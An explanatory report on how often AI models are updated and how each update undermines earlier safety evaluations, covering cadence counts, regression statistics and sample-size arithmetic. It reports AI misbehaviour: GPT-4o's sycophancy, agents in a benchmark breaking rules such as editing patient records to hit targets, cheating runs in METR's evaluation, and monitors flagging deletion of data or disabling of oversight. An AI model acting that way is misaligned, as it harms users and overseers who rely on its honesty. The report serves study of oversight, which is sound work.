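# How often AI models are updated, and what each update costs safety oversight

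## What a model update is and how often updates happen

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. A model update is any change that the provider makes to the weights of a model already in use, or to the instructions, filters and serving software around it. Providers update models to add abilities, cut costs, fix faults and close safety gaps, at intervals that now range from hours to months. Each update also creates a problem for the people who oversee the model, because their test results, alarms and legal paperwork are based on the previous version.

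Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the long and expensive stage, they fit the weights to a very large body of text to produce a base model, which can continue almost any passage but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using example answers, ratings and exercises with checkable solutions, until the model works as an assistant. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, throughout the process. They pick a checkpoint for release and test, for instance, how well it writes code and whether it will help someone who asks how to make a weapon. Then they copy it onto many servers and open it to the public through a chatbot or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

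From then on the weights normally stay the same. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) describes the deployed model as frozen between versions. A chatbot can appear to learn during a conversation because its input text changes, and sometimes a file of stored notes does too, but the next user gets the same weights. Developers have several reasons to freeze the weights. Many servers have to run identical copies. Further training on one task can damage the model's behaviour elsewhere, and a model that learned directly from its users would also learn from malicious ones. Freezing also makes testing meaningful, since a test result holds for one particular set of weights.

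### Five kinds of change

The largest change is a new base model. The developer repeats pretraining, often with more data or a different design, and almost any behaviour can shift. The change is visible to everyone because the model has a new name and a launch announcement, and it usually gets new safety tests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored the public documentation of nine companies that sell API access to their own models, and six of them documented substantial re-evaluation at major releases. A new model counts as an update only when it replaces an old one. Customers who stay on the old version notice nothing until the provider retires it, which may happen soon. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third model from the access route used in the tests. The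 notice periods in providers' documentation ranged from zero to six months.

Further post-training of an existing base model costs much less than training a new one. It also changes the weights, though usually by less, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a release with a slightly higher version number uses a new base model or an old one. Whether customers notice an update depends on the model name their software calls. A snapshot name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one fixed copy. An alias, such as gpt-5, refers to whichever copy the provider currently recommends, so customers who call the alias receive updates automatically. All nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to a fixed copy, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias stood for.

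A silent update changes a model without changing the version name that users see. It can also be any of the other kinds of update. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the API name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while moving it through ten documented releases. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same API name, with a version less prone to repeating itself (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Verbal tics in frontier language models*). Abraham and Bucknall use "silent" more narrowly, for changes without public disclosure. Neither example meets that definition, since both companies published notes, but users who see only the name still can't tell that the model has changed.

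Unannounced changes are harder to establish. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next, and suggests a hidden infrastructure change as the cause. This is weak evidence, because a single failure could easily come from the normal variation in a language model's answers. In experiments by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the same version of a model gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

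A provider can also change the instructions or filters around a model without changing its weights. The instructions form a system prompt, a standing text placed ahead of every conversation. The filters are mostly classifiers, smaller models that screen requests and answers. Changing them can turn one model into two products. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and Anthropic restricts who may use it. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. These changes are the hardest for outsiders to see, because providers rarely open their production prompts and classifiers to inspection. None of the seven companies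 in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

In continual learning, the last of the five, the weights keep changing while people use the model, so there is no finished version to name or test. Only the provider can track the changes, and only if it saves checkpoints. Very short update cycles, such as the roughly five-hour cycle at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, come close to this. An endpoint that keeps its name when the model behind it is replaced is weaker evidence of continual learning, because the weights may stay fixed between replacements. Wu and colleagues note that ByteDance offers an "evolving" endpoint of this kind alongside its dated snapshots.

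### How often companies release models

Most published estimates of how often models are updated are based on launches of named models, because launches are easy to date. *The Release Clock*, a blog essay (Segreto, 2026), counts 67 releases of flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026, treating several models launched on the same day as one release. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the part of 2026 covered.

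That gap is the time between one release and the next, whichever companies make them, and it can shrink even if no company releases models more often. Suppose one company releases a model every 56 days. If seven companies do the same on unrelated dates, a new model appears every 8 days on average. Release rates add, so if the companies' own gaps are g₁, g₂ and so on, the combined gap is 1 / (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …).

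Segreto acknowledges this composition effect and also gives the average gap between releases for individual companies. Anthropic's fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Google's widened in 2026. Converting these averages to yearly rates gives a rough idea of how much of the acceleration comes from companies releasing faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together went from about 7 releases a year in 2024 to about 23 in 2026, while all seven companies together went from about 13 to about 46. Roughly half of the increase therefore comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rest comes from the other five, including newer entrants.

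SwiftAlerts found a similar split using a stricter rule that excludes point releases and minor checkpoints. Under that rule, Anthropic made six releases in the year to mid-2026, OpenAI five, Google four and DeepSeek two. Over the period studied, Anthropic's annual rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled. DeepSeek's held steady, and Google's was flat until a burst in the second quarter of 2026. Both blogs also list no frontier model from Meta after April 2025. That is doubtful, because Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an Indian newspaper report, credits Meta with seven models in 2026 alone. Some of the seven may have come out after the blogs' cut-off dates, but it would be surprising if all of them had.

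The measured frequency of updates depends a good deal on the counting rules. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, puts the gap between Anthropic's releases at 46 days in the first half of 2026 and 26 in the second, whereas Segreto puts it at 29 days for nearly the same months as the 46-day figure. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses one of the broader counts, but it is a weak source because it was generated automatically from a public release tracker.

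| Count | Companies | What counts as a release | Average gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | Seven, mostly American | Flagship text and reasoning models; same-day launches count once | 38 (2023), 29 (2024), 14 (2025), 8 (2026, to 16 July) |
| Keenable | Ten | Public frontier language models of all sizes | 17.4 (2023), 6.6 (2024), 4.3 (2025) |
| 新智元 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Flagship models | 19 (2026, to 22 September) |
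| 新智元 | Ten Chinese developers | Flagship models | Just over 9 (same period) |
| Amar Ujala | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Major proprietary models, lighter ones included | About 7 (44 models in 2026, to 18 November) |

Lists centred on American laboratories also miss many releases. NDTV, citing a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, compared with at least 10 to 12 launches or updates by the large American laboratories. Releases are also unevenly spaced. According to TecAdmin's list, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released a total of eight models between 9 and 18 November 2026, so an outside team that tests several companies' models would have faced most of a month's work in ten days.

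Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps more careful dated records of models and their test scores, but it built them to study capability rather than updating. One dataset includes only the mainline numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another includes only models that beat every earlier one. Epoch AI cautions that some ways of charting such data automatically make more frequent releases look like faster progress. Record-setting models arrive irregularly. In Epoch AI's table of reasoning models that led its capability index, o1 followed o1-mini after 96 days, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed o1 after 104, and o3 took the lead only 16 days later. Many releases set no record but still give users a model with different weights.

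Customers also seem to switch models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. In that data, AI models have a "half-life" of about six weeks, and most AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel sells to software developers, who probably change models sooner than a hospital or a bank would.

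### What 143 changelogs contain

Launch counts leave out the smaller changes that companies list in changelogs, the dated notes that accompany a product. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It described the work in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The researchers sorted the updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of systemic risk in the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. Systemic risk here means large-scale harm that can follow from a model's abilities or its reach into other products and services. The updates they discuss include greater capabilities (longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet), new features (web search in Mistral's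 chatbot), releases on new platforms (Google's Gemini app on iPhones), minor performance gains, developer tools and safety improvements.

They judged that 61.1% of updates could raise systemic risk and that 4.8% focused on safety and security. They also found that updated models had average accuracy gains over their first release of 10.2% on graduate-level questions and 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. The Future Society uses the results to argue that some updates need heavier review than others.

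The 61.1% is based on The Future Society's own classification of what each type of change could do. Nobody tested the models for danger before and after each update. An iPhone app, for example, counts as expanded deployment, and therefore as a change that may raise risk, even though it need not alter the model's weights. The 4.8% covers updates that centred on safety, but capability releases may also include safety fixes. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the percentages may count individual changes or labels, several of which can appear in one changelog.

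The period ends in January 2025, before most of the acceleration in the release counts, and the sample includes no Chinese developer. Changelogs also contain only what a company chose to write down, so the count of 143 excludes undisclosed changes to prompts, filters or weights. Eight of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined kept public release notes, but only two explicitly flagged safety-relevant changes in them.

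Even so, the study suggests that updates are much more frequent than launches. It has 143 entries from five providers over sixteen months, an average of one per provider every 17 days. Segreto counted more than 100 days between flagship releases at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. The two lists were built differently, but a rough comparison suggests that documented updates were about six times as frequent as flagship releases.

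### The work that follows an update

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do and under what conditions it behaves harmfully. Monitoring means watching the model in use, with classifiers, a second model, human reviewers or probes that read its internal activity. Data localisation is a legal or contractual duty to store or process certain data inside a given territory. It may require a provider to install, test and log the same update separately in several places.

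*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, sets out a modest minimum for evaluation. Whoever runs the system should try each update on a fixed set of requests, which shows whether old behaviour has got worse, and on a fresh set that differs from it. The framework also defines a simple measure of change between version t and version t+1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome the system produces for it, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. D is the share of requests whose outcome type differs between the two versions. If 30 out of 1,000 requests differ, D is 3%, and someone has to inspect those 30 cases, some of which may be improvements. D does not detect a change from a safe answer to a dangerous one, because both count as answering, so the tester must also score the content.

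Total oversight work in a year is the number of updates multiplied by the work each one needs. On Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days to 29, which quadruples the number of releases in a year. The oversight work quadruples too if every release needs the full set of checks, but it may hardly grow if most need only a few hours of comparison with the previous version.

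## Why test results may no longer hold after an update

How much checking an update needs depends on how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version. In ordinary software, an engineer can often work this out from the change itself, because someone divided the program into parts and recorded which parts depend on which. But in a language model, many of the same weights contribute to knowledge of chemistry, good manners and refusing dangerous requests, so a developer who trains the model to write better spreadsheets may also change when it refuses.

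### How a small change spreads

Training consists of many small corrections. For each batch of examples, the training software computes a loss L, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the wanted output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it:

w_new = w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the size of the step. Now take a behaviour that the developer is not working on, such as the probability B that the model refuses a particular harmful request. For a small step, B changes by roughly

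ΔB ≈ −η ∇B · ∇L

The product on the right is zero only if the two behaviours depend on different weights or the effects cancel. Because so many weights serve both behaviours, neither condition is likely to hold exactly. One training step changes little, but a fine-tuning run can take thousands of steps, and small shifts in the same direction add up. The loss penalises a lost refusal only if the developer includes refusals in the training data. In severe cases, known as catastrophic forgetting, a model loses an old skill while learning a new one. *RADE* cites this risk as a reason to change the weights less often and to keep new facts in a store outside the model, where staff can correct or delete them.

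Narayanan and Kapoor's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay on an early study of model updates, distinguishes a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Pretraining supplies most of the capabilities, and later fine-tuning affects which of them the model displays. A model that refuses to explain a poison may still contain the knowledge, so a finding about refusals is likely to go out of date sooner than a finding about knowledge. The distinction is less sharp than it was in 2023. The gains in The Future Society's changelog study suggest that capability results go out of date too.

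### Better on average, worse on individual cases

Developers usually judge an update by its average score, which can rise while many individual answers get worse. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong:

negative flip rate = cases right before and wrong after / all cases

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) measured this rate on pairs of successive open models. They gave both models in a pair the same extra training for a task and compared the answers item by item. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding, accuracy rose from 72.74% with Meta's Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, but 10.27% of the items went from right to wrong. About 10.44% must have gone from wrong to right, so roughly one item in five changed while accuracy moved by less than 0.2 points.

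An update that clearly improves a model's overall accuracy can still make it fail problems it used to solve. On a set of school mathematics problems, the same update raised accuracy from 24.45% to 33.09%, but 8.49% of all the problems, more than a third of those Llama 1 had solved, went from right to wrong.

Echterhoff and colleagues found fewer negative flips where the new model was much better than the old one, and more where the two scored about the same. This suggests a problem for frequent updates, which tend to bring small gains. But the study mostly compared new base models with similar scores, and a light fine-tune of one base model would probably change fewer answers. Some flips are also due to chance, because two training runs of the same model do not give identical answers.

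Echterhoff and colleagues propose training a further version of the model, pulling it towards the old model where it gets an answer wrong and towards the updated model elsewhere. This cut negative flips in the HellaSwag example by 40%, to about 6.1% of items, and accuracy also rose. The method helped much less when the old model was weak, and they warn that it may carry the old model's biases into the new one.

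These studies measured task accuracy and did not test safety, but the same arithmetic applies to refusals. A new version can refuse more harmful requests in total and still answer one that the old version refused, such as a request for help with a weapon. *RADE* similarly argues that when a change is meant only to make a model cheaper or faster to run, a tiny average loss of accuracy can be serious if it falls on rare cases with severe consequences.

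### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update had done well on most of its tests, but it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It gave a brief explanation that week in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a fuller one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

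OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. Each update's post-training included reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses using several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. Teams often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one candidate update.

The April candidate combined several changes, including to how it used feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its earlier account, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term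 feedback.

In the usual review that followed, the candidate generally scored well on fixed sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

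Some of the expert testers who try each candidate by hand reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good quantitative results. It released the update, but later called that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff had to keep the service stable. The faulty weights were in wide use for roughly four days.

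OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised to give hand testing more weight and sometimes try an update on volunteers first. It said it would announce subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

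All of this comes from OpenAI. Neither account gives sycophancy scores for the two versions or an experiment that removes one change at a time, so the explanation of the cause is an informed guess. The account of the testing is more reliable, since OpenAI had little reason to invent a gap in its own checks. Testing the changes individually could not show their combined effect, and the tests of the combination covered only the behaviours that someone had thought to measure.

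### What researchers found in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The results attracted wide attention because GPT-4 seemed to have got much worse. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, in about 638 characters on average, but in June it did not follow the instruction to think step by step and mostly replied with a single word.

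The first version of the study used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composites and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites and still found a fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results are probably consistent, because the composites were chosen differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most such numbers have an obvious factor like 2 or 3, while Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version seems to have recognised easy composites and guessed on hard ones.

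A similar dispute arose over code. On 50 easy exercises, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in quotation marks that a chat window displays neatly but a Python interpreter rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test had not checked whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, GPT-4's success rate rose between the two versions, from 52% to 70%. However, the prompt had asked for code only, so a company that fed the output straight into its own software would still have seen most of the programs fail.

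GPT-4's safety results improved over the same three months. It directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8% without the jailbreak, which is at the edge of what chance could produce in 100 questions. With the jailbreak, it answered nearly everything both times. Safety results for one of a provider's models were therefore little help in predicting how the next update would affect another.

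Chen and colleagues could only observe the two versions from outside, whereas Qi and colleagues did the training themselves in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). In part of their work, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, and then sent it harmful requests. A GPT-4 judge gave 31.8% of the responses a high-harm rating. Adding 250 examples of safe refusals to the training data lowered this to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 gave a similar result, 22.1%. In every case the model was less safe than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made a small Llama 2 chat model less safe, by amounts that varied across categories of harm.

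The study by Qi and colleagues is good evidence that safety training can erode without anyone intending harm. It is less direct evidence about providers' own updates, because it tested the kind of fine-tuning that customers do, on models from 2023. A provider normally repeats much of its safety training when it builds a new version. Safety training can also make a model worse in other ways. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which safety fine-tuning made a model harder to jailbreak but less robust on classification tasks.

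### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest case of training changing behaviour it did not target is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found after fine-tuning a model to write insecure code, a narrow fault with no obvious connection to ethics or politics. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. It could still refuse directly harmful requests, so it might have passed a safety check that consisted only of such requests.

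Researchers later found the same effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families after training models on other narrow kinds of bad advice. In some experiments, they changed the model only by adding a very small set of weights. The number of weights an update adds or changes is therefore a poor guide to how much testing it needs.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied why narrow fine-tuning causes broad damage that varies from one question to the next. They recorded the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The shift on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on unrelated test questions, as expected if both depend on shared weights. The model's activity before fine-tuning also partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If that holds in other models, testers could focus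 on the behaviours most at risk. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well while keeping the model better aligned elsewhere.

All these experiments used deliberately bad training data. A careful provider would filter out insecure code and dangerous advice, so the results do not show how often ordinary updates cause emergent misalignment. A provider could still cause something similar by accident, for example by using a reward signal that favours wrong answers. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, cites a case in which the scores used to accept updates rose while correctness on outside tests fell.

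### Safety across successive versions

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) compares old and new versions from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. In each scenario, the model works as an agent on a computer and is given a task with a performance target it cannot honestly reach. In one, it must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and it has permission to edit the records of 25 others whose laboratory values are just over the limit. Each scenario has two wordings, one that demands the result and one that only mentions its importance. Four AI judges scored the agents' actions, and a run counted as misaligned if the agent deliberately broke a rule to reach the target.

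| Family | Versions | Old rate | New rate | Clear of sampling noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | Yes, worse |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | Yes, worse |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | No |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | No |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | No |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | No, but average severity fell |
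| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | No, but average severity fell |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | No |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | No, but average severity fell |

The rate fell in five model families and rose in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios. Even Gemini's fall of nearly 12 points could be noise. The scenarios are artificial and no human checked the judges' scores, so the rates are not estimates of how often these models misbehave in real use. The comparison between versions is more reliable because both were tested on the same tasks.

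Safety also rose and fell across generations of Google's open Gemma models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to evolve prompts that draw out harmful content, running it three times per model. On average, the attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. Three runs are too few for statistical significance, as acknowledged in the paper, but Gemma 3 did worst every time. The types of harmful content the models were most likely to produce also changed. Cybercrime was the largest problem in the first three generations but nearly disappeared in the fourth, where attacks seeking misinformation still succeeded 52.8% of the time.

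In the same study, attacks that worked on one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only with prompts that had broken Gemma 2 would have seen a low failure rate and missed that Gemma 3 was easier to attack. This result supports *RADE*'s advice to test each update on new requests as well as on a fixed set.

Other studies found that safety improved. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers for care robots and found fewer safety violations in newer ones. The rank correlation between release date and violation rate was −0.612, where −1 would mean that every newer model had fewer violations than every older one. Claude and GPT models improved steadily, while Gemini and Qwen models improved less consistently. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a test with text and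 images in several languages, found that the average success rate of attacks fell from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 and again to Qwen3. The gains were larger in languages with plenty of training data.

GPT models became safer with each release in the robot test, but less safe between versions 5.1 and 5.5 when under pressure to meet a target. Both results can be true because the tests measure different behaviours. Developers may improve fastest on the harms they already test for, though the setback in Gemma 3 does not fit this explanation well.

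Test results also depend on which versions are compared. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* tracked the gap between how often models write code that works and how often they write code that is also secure. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models, the gap narrowed between the first version and the newest, but it widened at the stage in between. The widening appeared with 50 attempts per task but not with one. Someone who compared only the first and newest versions would have reported steady progress and missed the worse version that customers had used in between.

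All these studies compare named releases, usually months apart. None follows a long series of small updates to one model, which is the case that matters most for a provider that updates every week or every few hours.

### How many test cases it takes to see a change

Testers who want to catch small changes need a great many test cases. Suppose that the old version fails a safety test at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂. The number of cases needed for each version is approximately

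n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, counting apparent changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so halving the change that one wants to see roughly quadruples the work. For an illustrative failure rate of 1%:

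| New failure rate | Test cases per version |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 280 |
| 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 1.1% | About 163,000 |

Many published safety tests are far smaller than this. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs out of 80. Those runs came from only 40 independent scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still reached 8.81%. If a later version failed 5% of the time, its failure rate would still be within that interval.

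Testers need fewer cases if they give both versions the same ones and count only those where the outcome differs. If the new version fails on everything the old one failed on, plus an extra 1% of cases, about 780 cases are enough to detect the rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. If the two versions fail on unrelated cases, the number needed returns to nearly 2,300. Negative flips therefore increase the number of test cases needed, as well as making updates less predictable.

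A slow decline is harder to catch than a sudden one. If each update raised the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points, a test with 2,300 cases per version would flag the change about 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. After fifty updates, the failure rate would have risen from 1% to 6%, yet every individual comparison may have looked fine. Fifty updates take about a year at one a week, or just over ten days at one every five hours.

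Testers can remedy this by comparing each new version with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. After ten such steps the failure rate is 2%, and a test on the same 2,300 cases has an 80% chance of detecting the increase from the original 1%. A baseline also helps with faults that carry over from one version to the next. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system that rewrites its own instructions. A flawed benchmark led the system to adopt an unsafe instruction, and later versions kept producing insecure code even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. Comparing two of those later versions would not reveal the fault, because both have it.

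Frequent testing also produces frequent false alarms. With one test per update and a 5% false-alarm rate, weekly updates produce about 2.6 false alarms a year even if the tested behaviour never changes, and updates every five hours produce about 88. A provider that tests 20 independent behaviours per update has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each time, and its staff may learn to dismiss alarms.

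A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more test cases. If a model is updated every five hours, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% cuts the number of false alarms for each behaviour from 88 a year to fewer than two. Detecting a rise in a behaviour's rate from 1% to 2% with the same reliability then takes about 5,000 cases per version instead of 2,300.

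## How much time and money a re-evaluation takes

A safety evaluation combines several kinds of work, and extra computers speed up only some of them. Automated benchmarks send the model a stored set of requests and score the answers. Agent tasks give it tools and a longer job, such as repairing a program. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make the model do harm. Trials with human participants compare what people achieve with and without the model's help. Analysts then interpret the results and write them up. Running the thousands of test cases that reveal a small change mainly takes computing power. Most of the other work depends on skilled people, who are harder to add at short notice.

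### What computers can repeat in hours

The requests in a benchmark do not depend on one another, so a provider with enough spare servers can send thousands at once and have the scores within hours. Outside testers can work fast too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model the company released that September, covers tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage. Apollo completed at least 30,000 runs of a single task in the three days it had.

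OpenAI's largest comparison used 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last turn, had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce a new ending, and used a language model to imitate the computer's responses. A monitor then looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. It flagged 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). Detecting a difference that small with 80% reliability takes about 30,000 cases per version, so the comparison was large enough. OpenAI could repeat it after every update for little more than the computing cost, but few outside testers have that many realistic tasks to replay.

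Automated tests need upkeep. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores in old system cards are not directly comparable with new ones. A fair comparison therefore requires running the old version again, which doubles the computing. OpenAI also dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack an agent, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. On 22 September, almost three weeks after Astra's release, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had configured the test wrongly.

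Smaller updates get many of the same tests. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. Both cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, factual errors and alignment. OpenAI can evidently repeat a broad set of tests every two or three weeks.

### What still takes people

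METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI models work on their own, published a dated account of its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR wanted to know the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It used 170 tasks, mostly in software. Human contractors had already timed most of them, so METR did not have to pay for that again.

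The agent runs then had to be reviewed. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Staff also read many failed runs to see whether the model or the task was at fault. They found seven problematic tasks, and excluding them raised the final estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

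METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and a newer one on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI said the newer checkpoint was final. The next day OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later, on 14 November. It had also asked OpenAI about matters it could not check itself, such as whether training had taught the model to hide its reasoning, and waited five days for the most critical answers.

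In those two weeks, METR judged only that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 with respect to automating AI research and surviving outside human control. It did not assess the model's alignment, persuasive abilities or usefulness for making weapons, and it could not finish a like-for-like comparison of different agent software.

Expert red-teaming has no natural end, because there is always another attack to try. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists published testing periods. It is a secondary source that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled and a person only spot-checked, though its dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max match METR's. It reports that Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5 and used more than 70 experts. Red-teaming of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024, continuing for more than a month after launch.

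Repeating this work costs less than doing it the first time, because testers can save successful attacks and reuse them. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models and adds new rounds of automated attacks. The new rounds matter because attacks on one generation of Gemma rarely worked on another. But automated testing may miss attacks that a biologist or a professional hacker would think of.

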